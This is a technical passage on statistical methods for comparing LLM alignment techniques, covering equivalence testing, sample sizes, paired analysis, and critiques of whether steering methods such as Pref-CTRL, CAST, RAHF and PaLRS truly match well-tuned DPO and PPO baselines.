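Suppose that two methods each answer 1,000 prompts, and that a judge prefers about 80% of each method's responses to a reference response. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two such win rates. If the analyst treats the two sets of results as separate samples, it is

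$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.16}{1000}} = 0.0179$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 percentage points, to each side. If DPO wins 80% of the time and the new method 78%, the interval for the difference runs from 5.5 points behind DPO to 1.5 points ahead. The difference is not significant, but a five-point deficit is about as consistent with the data as a one-point lead.

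This kind of "match" is easier to get with less data. With 100 prompts the interval is about 11 points either way, so a method could trail by ten points and still show no significant difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a non-significant result on an ordinary test of difference can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small or too noisy to reveal one.

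Equivalence testing can. The analyst first chooses a margin $m$. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a standard primer, recommends basing it on the smallest effect that anyone would care about. The analyst then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the new method is worse by at least $m$ and that it is better by at least $m$. If $d$ is the observed difference, both of these must hold at the 5% level:

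$$\frac{d + m}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m - d}{SE} > 1.645$$

This procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The analyst assumes an important difference, rather than no difference, until the data rule it out, so a small sample makes equivalence harder to show.

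The table is for a new method that trails by one point, with both win rates near 80% and a margin of two points. The equivalence column gives the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

| Prompts per method | Standard error (points) | p-value, difference | p-value, equivalence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Equivalent within two points |
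| 40,000 | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | Different, but equivalent within two points |

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, as in the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), an English-Korean puzzle benchmark, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a five-point margin in advance. One model setup passed against GPT-5.2 at that margin, but another comparison, with Opus 4.6, passed only at seven points, which the paper calls "near-parity there, not a match".

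Claims that one method matches another rarely state a numerical margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Ten were purely qualitative, using phrases such as "negligible" loss. The other six cited a measured result, but none of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. These claims concern compression rather than alignment, but they have the same form as "matches DPO".

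### How many prompts a match requires

The number of prompts depends on the margin, on the noise and on how much risk of failure the researcher accepts. For two separate samples with the same true win rate $p$, the usual formula, which Zarathu uses in an online sample-size calculator, becomes

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,\big(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2}\big)^2}{m^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $\beta$ is the chance that the test misses a true equivalence. The formula halves $\beta$ because, with no true difference, bad luck can push the result past either limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 90% power (so $\beta = 0.10$), both $z$ values are 1.645. For a win rate of 80% and a margin of two points,

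$$n = \frac{0.32 \times 3.29^2}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}700$$

prompts per method. Halving the margin multiplies this by four, to about 35,000. If the new method is truly one point worse, the test must separate one point from two, and the requirement at the original margin rises to about 27,000. Wide margins are much cheaper. UC Davis Health gives a clinical example with a response rate of 85%, a margin of ten points and 80% power, for which 219 patients per group are enough.

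Researchers can improve on these figures because both methods usually answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for every model and some are hard, so comparing the results prompt by prompt cancels part of the noise. If the two standard errors are equal, then by Miller's formula, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves both the variance and the number of prompts needed.

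Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, in practice, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, half the unpaired figure. At a win rate of 80%, the interval for 1,000 prompts then shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.5, and the two-point margin requires about 4,300 prompts instead of 8,700. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the variance further. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4.

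The reduction depends on how often the two methods get different results on the same prompt. Singh found a median disagreement of 12% between compressed models and their originals, which would lower the requirement to about 3,200. (Singh's tables give 1,855, but they are calculated for 80% power and do not halve $\beta$, which leaves a 60% chance of success when the models are equal.) A steered model and a DPO model probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy.

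Pairing also shows differences between methods that don't appear in their win rates. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet in 128 of those it answered different questions correctly. Two alignment methods can likewise have equal win rates while one does better on medical questions and the other on refusals.

### Pref-CTRL against DPO

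Ashrafi and colleagues claim that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, based on tests with two preference datasets. Stanford SHP contains Reddit posts with pairs of comments, and the higher-rated comment in each pair counts as preferred. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers tested two models, Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts from each dataset.

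Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.1, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each judged every response against the one humans had preferred. Each cell below gives the win rate of the full Pref-CTRL method, then DPO's, then the gap in percentage points. The last column gives the average score from the reward model UltraRM, where a number closer to zero is better.

| Dataset and model | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge | Average reward |
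|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | 73.5 / 71.8 (+1.7) | 70.0 / 70.7 (−0.7) | 53.7 / 56.3 (−2.6) | −2.454 / −2.342 |
| SHP, Hermes | 80.4 / 83.5 (−3.1) | 76.4 / 79.1 (−2.7) | 61.4 / 65.8 (−4.4) | −2.166 / −2.153 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 82.9 / 85.1 (−2.2) | 85.6 / 89.0 (−3.4) | 74.6 / 81.2 (−6.6) | −5.288 / −5.591 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | 85.7 / 86.8 (−1.1) | 84.3 / 78.7 (+5.6) | 73.6 / 75.8 (−2.2) | −4.268 / −4.297 |

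DPO has the higher win rate in ten of the twelve cells, including all four that GPT-5.1 judged. It leads by an average of 1.2 points with the Llama judge, 0.3 with the DeepSeek judge and 4.0 with GPT-5.1. The results clearly favour DPO, although the cells are not twelve independent trials, since three judges scored the same responses.

Ashrafi and colleagues give no equivalence margin and no confidence interval for the comparison with DPO. If intervals are estimated from the win rates, treating the samples as unpaired, four of the twelve gaps are significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple comparisons. Three of them favour DPO: the gap on SHP with Hermes as judged by GPT-5.1, and the gaps on HH-RLHF with Vicuna as judged by GPT-5.1 and by DeepSeek. The fourth is Pref-CTRL's 5.6-point lead. The other eight gaps are not significant, but this does not show that the methods perform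 equally.

None of the twelve results establishes equivalence within two points. Every 90% interval extends at least 2.4 points to each side, so even an observed gap of zero would have failed. With a five-point margin, chosen here only for illustration, four results would pass: three of the four from the Llama judge, and the DeepSeek judge's result for SHP with Vicuna. No GPT-5.1 result would pass. A paired analysis would narrow the intervals. So would a larger test, which was possible because HH-RLHF has 8,550 test examples and SHP has 18,400.

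The choice of judge matters as much as the sample size. For Hermes on HH-RLHF, Pref-CTRL leads DPO by 5.6 points with the DeepSeek judge but trails by 2.2 with GPT-5.1. A researcher using only the DeepSeek judge could have reported a significant win over DPO on that test, even though DPO is ahead on every test with GPT-5.1. The lead also changes for Vicuna on SHP, where Pref-CTRL is ahead by 1.7 points with the Llama judge and behind by 2.6 with GPT-5.1. A confidence interval computed from one judge's verdicts does not account for any bias behind these disagreements.

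Average reward gives a different result again, with DPO ahead on SHP and Pref-CTRL ahead on HH-RLHF. But UltraRM, which computes this reward, also supplied the training scores for Pref-CTRL's value network. During generation, Pref-CTRL therefore steers toward higher estimates of the same score used to evaluate it, while DPO never uses UltraRM. The score can also disagree with the judges. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, RE-Control has a better average reward than DPO (−5.408 against −5.591), but its win rate is lower with all three judges, by 3.2 to 7.9 points.

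The judges also did not compare Pref-CTRL responses with DPO responses. Both win rates are against human-preferred responses, so they cannot show how often a judge would choose one method over the other. If two methods each beat the human-preferred responses 80% of the time, but one usually wins by more, that one could still win 60% of direct comparisons between them.

### CAST against DPO, BiPO and LoReFT

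Zhang and colleagues used three tasks to test their claim that CAST is "DPO-competitive". In ConFiQA, the model must answer from a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training. In TL;DR, it summarises Reddit posts, and a DeepSeek model compares each summary with a human-written one, in both orders. In IMDb, it continues film reviews, and a classifier measures how positive the continuation is.

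The table gives the results for the first two tasks as percentages. "Contains" means the output includes the answer from the text. "Exact" means the output is only that answer. CAST appears in two configurations, one that edits every token and one that edits only the prompt.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | BiPO | LoReFT | CAST, every token | CAST, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B: contains | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.98 | 82.96 | 81.93 | 82.52 |
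| ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B: exact | 3.71 | 43.99 | 70.80 | 52.05 | 0.00 | 64.65 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B: contains | 39.26 | 79.30 | 84.91 | 89.94 | 82.96 | 66.75 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B: exact | 0.15 | 3.86 | 75.15 | 77.25 | 16.31 | 24.95 |
| TL;DR win rate, GPT-J-6B | 44.43 | 62.11 | 51.86 | 47.07 | 61.72 | 52.83 |
| TL;DR win rate, LION-Llama-3-8B | 71.39 | 84.67 | 78.03 | 67.48 | 79.10 | 82.81 |

On Llama, CAST has an exact-match score of 0.00, against 43.99 for DPO. With edits to the prompt only, the score is 64.65. CAST scored zero even though 82% of its outputs contained the right answer. In one example, the expected answer was "Jane Conrad" and the output was "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist," which is not an exact match. DPO has the same problem on Qwen, where 79% of its outputs contain the answer but only 4% match it exactly. A large part of the exact-match gap may therefore reflect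 how briefly a model answers rather than how faithfully it follows the text.

The looser metric has the opposite fault, because it also counts outputs that mention the answer in order to reject it. For example, the text of one question names David Leitch as the director of a film. The unsteered Llama model replied "Michael Chaves, not David Leitch," which the metric counts as a success.

Unlike Ashrafi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues publish paired 95% intervals for many of their comparisons with DPO. On Llama, CAST with edits to every token trails DPO on the "contains" metric by 7.0 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 8.7. On Qwen, the same configuration leads by 3.7 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.3. Pairing lowers the variance by about 35% on Llama and 55% on Qwen, compared with unpaired intervals from the same scores.

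The closest result to a match comes from the GPT-J summarisation test, where CAST trails DPO by 0.4 points. The interval runs from 3.9 points behind to 3.1 points ahead, and Zhang and colleagues warn that "an interval spanning zero does not establish equivalence". With 512 posts, the data would support equivalence within four points if anyone had chosen that margin beforehand, but not within two. Judging by the interval's width, a two-point margin would require about 4,500 posts. On the LION model, CAST is clearly behind, by 5.6 points, with edits to every token. With edits to the prompt only, it is 1.9 points behind, and the interval again includes zero.

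All these intervals reflect uncertainty from sampling the test inputs, for one set of trained models. They do not include the variation from retraining the controllers with another random seed.

BiPO and LoReFT are stronger than CAST on some tests and much weaker on others. On ConFiQA with Qwen, both beat CAST and DPO on both metrics. With Llama, both score close to CAST and below DPO on "contains", but beat DPO on exact match. On summarisation, however, BiPO trails DPO by 10.3 points on GPT-J and 6.6 on LION, while LoReFT trails it by 15.0 and 17.2. On LION, LoReFT also scores below the starting model. A hidden-state method's success on short factual answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on longer text. The ConFiQA results may also reflect the particular DPO models, which were released checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues did not train.

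### When each metric has a different best configuration

If a reader takes the higher of CAST's two scores in each row, CAST beats DPO on three of the six scores in the table and trails by at most 6.4 points on the rest. Neither configuration does that well alone. With edits to every token, CAST beats DPO on two scores, both on Qwen, and trails by as much as 44 points. With edits to the prompt only, it beats DPO on the exact-match scores for Llama and Qwen and trails by as much as 12.6 points.

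Choosing a configuration for each task is reasonable if the researcher does so on validation data. A user who wants summaries can edit only the prompt on LION and every token on GPT-J. Choosing a configuration for each metric within a task is not, because a deployed model runs in one configuration at a time. On Qwen, a user can get 83.0% on "contains" with 16.3% on exact match, or 66.8% with 25.0%, but not 83.0% with 25.0%. Picking the higher of two noisy test scores also tends to overstate how well the chosen configuration will do on new inputs.

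A claim that one method is at least as good as another on every metric has to hold within a single configuration. On ConFiQA with Qwen, CAST meets this standard when it edits every token, scoring significantly better than DPO on both metrics. With Llama, it doesn't meet the standard in either configuration.

### The same reward at the same KL divergence

A single score can mislead when a method's strength is adjustable. Raising the steering strength usually increases the reward at first, but it also moves the model further from its original behavior. A fairer comparison measures each method's reward at the same KL divergence from the original model.

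Zhang and colleagues studied this question on IMDb, with GPT-2-large and 2,048 prompts. The reward was the classifier's probability that the text is positive minus its probability that the text is negative. DPO had a reward of 0.860 at a KL divergence of 0.0183 per token. Zhang and colleagues ran CAST at ten steering strengths, using only the four heads that supported positive sentiment. They estimated, by interpolating between these points, that CAST reaches DPO's reward at a KL divergence of about 0.0166 per token, 9% lower than DPO's. BiPO and LoReFT did not reach that reward at any of the strengths tested.

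This is the best evidence in the CAST experiments that a hidden-state method can equal DPO, but it compares a curve for CAST with a single point for DPO. DPO models trained with other values of $\beta$ would trace a second curve. Without that curve, the experiment shows only that CAST can reach the operating point of one DPO model with slightly less movement, not that it offers a better trade-off than DPO in general. Zhang and colleagues also give no interval for the KL difference, which is small enough that a new sample of continuations might change it.

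Two methods are hard to rank unless they have the same reward or the same KL divergence. When Zhang and colleagues add the four supporting controllers to the DPO model at a strength of 0.4, the reward rises to 0.941, but the KL divergence also rises, to 0.0279. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a user minds the higher divergence.

### Close to DPO without being equal

Ashrafi and colleagues set out mainly to improve on RE-Control, and the full version of Pref-CTRL has a higher win rate than RE-Control in all twelve cells. They call Pref-CTRL's closeness to DPO "a remarkable result for a test-time approach". This is a reasonable argument, because a method that doesn't change the model's weights can be switched off, and one frozen model can serve users with different preferences. Someone who needs that flexibility may accept a win rate two or three points lower.

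CAST can be useful even if it does not match DPO. Adding its controllers to a GPT-J model already trained with DPO raised the summarisation win rate from 62.1% to 68.6%, with an interval for the gain of 3.5 to 9.5 points. On LION, the same configuration gained 0.9 points, with an interval that includes zero.

If a method only needs to come close, the natural test is non-inferiority, which uses only one of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test. The researcher sets the largest loss that the method's other advantages would justify, then tries to rule out a larger one. At a win rate of 80%, ruling out a loss of more than two points with 90% power requires about 6,900 unpaired prompts per method, somewhat fewer than a full equivalence test requires. If the acceptable loss were five points, Pref-CTRL would pass in five of its twelve cells, none of them judged by GPT-5.1.

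Another useful measure is how much of DPO's improvement the hidden-state method keeps. We can calculate this for CAST because the starting model's scores are available. On GPT-J, DPO raises the win rate by 17.7 points and CAST by 17.3, or 98% as much, while BiPO achieves 42% of DPO's gain and LoReFT 15%. On LION, CAST keeps 86% of DPO's gain in its better configuration and 58% in the other. Ashrafi and colleagues do not list the unmodified models' win rates alongside those of DPO and Pref-CTRL, so a two-point gap there could be a small or large part of DPO's gain.

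## How strong the RLHF and DPO baselines were

Every comparison so far has taken the DPO model's score as given, but a poorly trained DPO model is easy to match. Some of the reported wins over PPO and DPO are due more to a weak baseline than to a strong hidden-state method.

### What makes a baseline fair

The baseline and the new method should start from the same model weights, because a better starting model can account for the whole difference in results. They should also train on the same preference data and be tuned about equally. If researchers pick the best of thirty configurations for one method but try only one for the other, part of the gap comes from the tuning.

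Training must also run long enough to change the model. After only a few tiny updates, a DPO model is still nearly the same as the starting model, so beating it is little different from beating the starting model.

A reader can check much of this without running code by comparing the baseline with simpler models. A PPO or DPO model should beat the model it started from. It should normally also beat SFT on the preferred responses, which ignores the rejected half of the data. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is a problem with the training run.

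### PPO in the RAHF experiments

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on dialogues from HH-RLHF and called the result the Base Model. They then applied each alignment method to it, using preference pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The table gives their results on three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives a score out of ten to answers to 80 two-turn questions. HIR (hindsight instruction relabeling) is an earlier method that turns feedback into instructions.

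| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Model | not given | 54.94 | not given |
| SFT on preferred responses | 73.48 | 55.94 | 4.77 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 55.39 | 4.54 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 56.22 | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 56.50 | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 56.58 | 5.74 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 57.27 | 5.51 |

The PPO baseline was weak, scoring 29 points below SFT on AlpacaEval even though RLHF is meant to improve on SFT. Human evaluators also found PPO weak, so the result isn't specific to GPT-4's judgments. Six volunteers compared 100 dialogues each, and both versions of RAHF beat PPO in 88% of comparisons and lost at most 3%. RAHF-Dual won 35% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 22%, while RAHF-SCIT won 41% and lost 21%. The rest were ties.

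The starting checkpoint is a plausible cause. PPO normally starts from an SFT model. Liu and colleagues write that they started all their models from the Base Model, which they treat as equivalent to that SFT model. If so, their PPO model was never trained to imitate UltraFeedback responses. It could learn about that dataset only through the reward model, while a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 kept it close to a model trained on HH-RLHF.

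If PPO instead started from the model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, it began at 73.48 and lost 29 points in training. A misleading reward model can cause a drop that large, but researchers would normally fix such a failed run before using it as a baseline. Under either explanation, RAHF's lead of more than 42 points over PPO is not evidence that RAHF beats competently run RLHF.

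The result also contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that methods without a reward model lag behind reinforcement learning, for which they cite their own experiments. In those experiments, DPO leads PPO by 39 points on AlpacaEval and by 0.9 on MT-Bench, and even plain SFT is far ahead of PPO on AlpacaEval. The claim holds only for SFT and HIR on the other two benchmarks, where SFT trails PPO by just 0.3 points on the leaderboard and 0.01 on MT-Bench.

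### DPO in the RAHF experiments

The DPO model is a much better baseline. It beats SFT by ten points on AlpacaEval and by 0.9 on MT-Bench, so the training clearly had an effect. RAHF's lead over it is smaller. On AlpacaEval, RAHF-Dual leads by 3.3 points and RAHF-SCIT by 3.8, without accounting for sampling error. On the leaderboard average, they lead by 0.08 and 0.77 respectively. On MT-Bench, RAHF-Dual is ahead by 0.06 and RAHF-SCIT is behind by 0.17.

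The leaderboard is weak evidence about preferences. Most of the improvement in the average score comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA scores rise from 42.71 for the Base Model to 50.51 with DPO and just over 52 with RAHF. For DPO and RAHF-Dual, the other five tests together add almost nothing to the improvement.

The margins are narrow enough that the model DPO started from matters. Liu and colleagues used the "preferred model" from RAHF-Dual, which is an SFT model, as DPO's reference model. That is normal practice if DPO also starts from the SFT model, but they also write that all their models started from the Base Model. If that includes DPO, its starting model and reference model were different. The SFT model already favours the preferred responses more than the Base Model does, so the value inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss would probably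 have started below zero, and DPO would have spent part of its training catching up with the reference model. DPO's high score fits better with a start from the SFT model, but the paper's description doesn't make clear which model was used.

The settings look sensible. Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for three epochs (passes through the data), with 128 pairs per step, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. They list only this configuration. A four-point gain from a different $\beta$ would have erased RAHF's lead on AlpacaEval, but the paper gives no evidence on whether such a gain was possible.

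RAHF also learned from more data than DPO. Liu and colleagues split their UltraFeedback training set into three parts. They trained DPO only on the first part, which they also used to train SFT, HIR, PPO's reward model and RAHF's helper models. They used the second part for PPO's reinforcement learning and RAHF's final stage.

Going by the listed settings, RAHF-SCIT processed 8,000 examples in that final stage (500 steps of 16), and RAHF-Dual processed 20,000 (2,500 steps of eight). The second part came from a dataset of preference pairs, so DPO could have used both its text and its labels. One can argue that RAHF had no unfair advantage, because its final-stage loss uses only prompts and responses, which makes the second part extra text rather than extra preferences. But someone choosing a method for the whole dataset needs to know how DPO does with all of it.

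Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, without PPO or RAHF-SCIT.

| Test | SFT on preferred responses | DPO | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 87.24 | 91.63 | 94.19 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 5.44 | 5.54 | 6.04 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 4.83 | 4.81 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 5.14 | 5.18 | 6.06 |

RAHF-Dual's clearest win over DPO in the paper is its 0.88 lead on MT-Bench with Mistral-7B. But DPO improves on SFT by only 0.04 there, compared with 0.91 on LLaMA2. DPO also scores lower on Mistral (5.18) than on LLaMA2 (5.68), although Mistral-7B is generally the stronger model and both Mistral baselines do better than their LLaMA2 counterparts on AlpacaEval.

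Liu and colleagues say they kept the setup from the LLaMA2 experiments. If that includes the DPO settings, they used a learning rate and $\beta$ chosen for a different model, which would be a common reason for DPO to perform poorly. RAHF-Dual worked well under the same transfer, which may be a real advantage, but this doesn't show that it is better than well-tuned DPO. Its lead also comes largely from the second turn, where it is 1.27 points, compared with 0.50 on the first, although the training data contained only single-turn dialogues.

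### PPO and DPO in the RE-Control experiments

Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with RLHF (using PPO) and DPO on Vicuna-7B, with prompts from HH-RLHF. RE-Control had the highest average reward, at 6.214, compared with 6.089 for PPO and 6.048 for DPO. It also had the highest diversity (0.824, compared with 0.815 for PPO and 0.807 for DPO) and coherence (0.579, compared with 0.559 for PPO and 0.567 for DPO), and its win rate was higher than either baseline's with GPT-4 as the judge.

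The gaps in reward are small. RE-Control's average lead over PPO is 0.125, and by the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with that much more reward wins about 53% of the time. RE-Control's value network, like Pref-CTRL's, also learned from the same reward model used to measure the results, while DPO never used that model.

Both baselines used LoRA adapters of rank 8, and Kong and colleagues list one configuration for each. PPO had a learning rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and ran for at most 10,000 updates. DPO ran for at most 10,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step. If it ran all of them, it trained on 160,000 pairs, which is about one pass through HH-RLHF and is long enough.

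The learning rate for DPO is more doubtful. Kong and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$, the default Rafailov and colleagues used when training all of a model's weights. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher, according to Thinking Machines, and the DPO adapter in the RAHF experiments had a rate 20 times higher. RE-Control's DPO model may therefore have learned less from its 160,000 pairs than it could have. Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control more carefully, choosing its step size and number of updates through a validation search that maximised the sum of coherence, diversity and average reward, the same three measures used in the comparison.

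The length limits may also have hurt the baselines. Kong and colleagues cut every generated response at 128 tokens, but they had trained PPO to generate up to 256 tokens and DPO on dialogues of up to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. They told GPT-4 not to penalise truncated responses, but they couldn't give a reward model the same instruction.

### DPO and SimPO in the PaLRS experiments

La Cava and Tagarelli compared PaLRS with DPO and SimPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, the coding test. PaLRS always used 100 preference pairs. To avoid putting DPO and SimPO at a disadvantage, they trained each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and took the best score it reached.

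On GSM8K, PaLRS tied with SimPO on the smallest model, Llama 1B, and beat both baselines on the other four, by 2% to 29%. On HumanEval, it tied with SimPO on Llama 8B and beat it on the rest by 9% to 28%. DPO did no better than SimPO on HumanEval. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%.

Dividing each PaLRS score by its reported gain gives the approximate baseline score. The table compares these implied scores with those of the unmodified models. The GSM8K estimate is based on the assumption that the reported gain is over the better of the two baselines.

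| Model | GSM8K: unmodified | GSM8K: best baseline | GSM8K: PaLRS | HumanEval: unmodified | HumanEval: SimPO | HumanEval: PaLRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

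In most rows, the baseline scores close to the unmodified model. On GSM8K, preference training did not improve Llama 3B or OLMo, and it seems to have made Mistral worse. Most of the baselines that PaLRS beats in these experiments are therefore models that preference training hardly improved.

The training schedule may explain this. The number of optimiser steps is the number of pairs times epochs, divided by the pairs per step, so the smallest run had about 10 steps (100 × 3 / 32). The table shows the DPO runs.

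| Preference pairs | Epochs | Pairs per step | Steps | Warm-up steps | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 32 | about 10 | 5 | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000 | 2 | 128 | about 16 | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 256 | about 39 | 20 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

During warm-up, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In the PaLRS experiments, warm-up takes up at least half of every run, and the rate starts to fall as soon as warm-up ends. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used 64 pairs per step, a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 150 warm-up steps, which is almost four times as many steps as the longest PaLRS DPO run had in total.

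A rough calculation shows how little these models could change. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, or less when the gradients disagree. Over warm-up and decay the rate averages about half its peak. In the largest run a weight could therefore move by roughly

$$39 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 10^{-7} \approx 10^{-5}$$

in total. The same sum for the 150 warm-up steps of Rafailov and colleagues comes to $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and their main training had not yet begun. La Cava and Tagarelli also raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 for the largest run, and say they kept its learning rate conservative to prevent "catastrophic drift from the base model". With 39 steps, the greater danger was that the model would not move at all.

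SimPO was trained for the same number of steps as DPO but at higher learning rates, about eleven times DPO's with 100 pairs, ten times with 1,000 and twice with 10,000. SimPO was the baseline that tied with PaLRS on Llama 1B, where its score rose from 0.34 to 0.41. One would expect this pattern if the DPO runs were undertrained, but SimPO also uses a different loss, so the learning rate may not be the cause.

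PaLRS got a useful improvement from only 100 preference pairs, and DPO can't do much with that few. The experiments support this claim fairly well. They don't support the broader claim that steering beats DPO when a user has 10,000 pairs, because DPO training used each of those pairs only once, in 39 small steps.

Accuracy in mathematics and code is also a narrow measure of human preference, which includes tone, relevance, detail and caution. Developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to raise accuracy on problems with checkable answers. OLMo had already received such training before La Cava and Tagarelli steered it. These two benchmarks don't show how PaLRS would compare with DPO on open-ended conversation, which RLHF and DPO were mainly built for.

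### Released DPO checkpoints in the CAST experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their released DPO models on the same inputs as CAST, with the same decoding rules and evaluator. They call this an evaluation-matched comparison and state that neither training data nor compute was matched.

These DPO models pass the simple check, beating their starting models by 30 to 40 points on ConFiQA's "contains" metric and by 13 to 18 points on summarisation. The GPT-J model's 62% win rate is also close to the figure of about 61% that Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 for DPO with GPT-J on the same task, though they used a different judge.

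The lack of matching between CAST and the DPO models could favour either side. CAST learned from 240 preference pairs for ConFiQA and 8,192 for summarisation, and the DPO models may have seen far more. But Zhang and colleagues trained and calibrated CAST with these tests in mind, while whoever trained the released models may have had other goals. The experiments can't establish how much of any performance gap comes from the method, the data or the purpose of the training.

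How close CAST appears to DPO may also depend on the quality of the DPO checkpoint. The LION models come from a study that searched for a well-optimised alignment recipe, while the GPT-J DPO model was uploaded by an individual user. When CAST edits every token, it comes within half a point of DPO on GPT-J but trails by 5.6 points on LION. This is consistent with a stronger baseline being harder to match, but there are only two models, and they differ in other ways. Training DPO from the same starting checkpoints on CAST's own pairs, with a few values of $\beta$ and the learning rate, could settle the question.

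### How much tuning changes the ranking

Comparisons of PPO and DPO show how much a ranking can depend on tuning. After DPO appeared in 2023, many researchers took it to be at least as good as PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that a well-tuned PPO beat DPO and the other methods tested on both dialogue and code. Three details were key to PPO's performance: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training instead of freezing it. The paper also found that DPO does worse when the model's own outputs differ much from the responses in the preference data, a problem that SFT on those responses reduces. The confusion over DPO's starting point in the RAHF experiments could therefore affect how its results there should be read.

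In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to eight points. In the RAHF experiments, by contrast, PPO scored 39 points below DPO on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a difference between the two algorithms is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

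*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) found the same sensitivity in methods related to DPO. It examined methods that combine SFT and preference training in one stage and had appeared weaker than DPO. Adding a separate SFT stage and a tunable $\beta$ raised the score of one of them, ASFT, by about eight points on AlpacaEval 2 and removed much of the apparent gap to DPO. That gain is more than twice RAHF's lead over DPO on the original AlpacaEval.

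Similarly, the hidden-state method RE-Control beat DPO in tests by Kong and colleagues, but lost to it with all three judges when Ashrafi and colleagues ran both methods on the same dataset and model. The two groups used different judges as well as different DPO runs, so differences in DPO training may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the first result alone would make RE-Control's lead look more secure than it was.

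### The case for default settings

Researchers who compare a new method with DPO can reasonably defend using default settings for DPO, because a full search over learning rates, $\beta$ and training length takes a lot of compute, and most people who use DPO won't do one either. La Cava and Tagarelli make a version of this argument when they say their baselines follow "established best practices" from NVIDIA, Hugging Face's TRL library and the original implementations.

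The trouble is that there is no single default to follow. The table compares the listed settings with those of Rafailov and colleagues.

| DPO run | Weights trained | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues' default | All | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64 |
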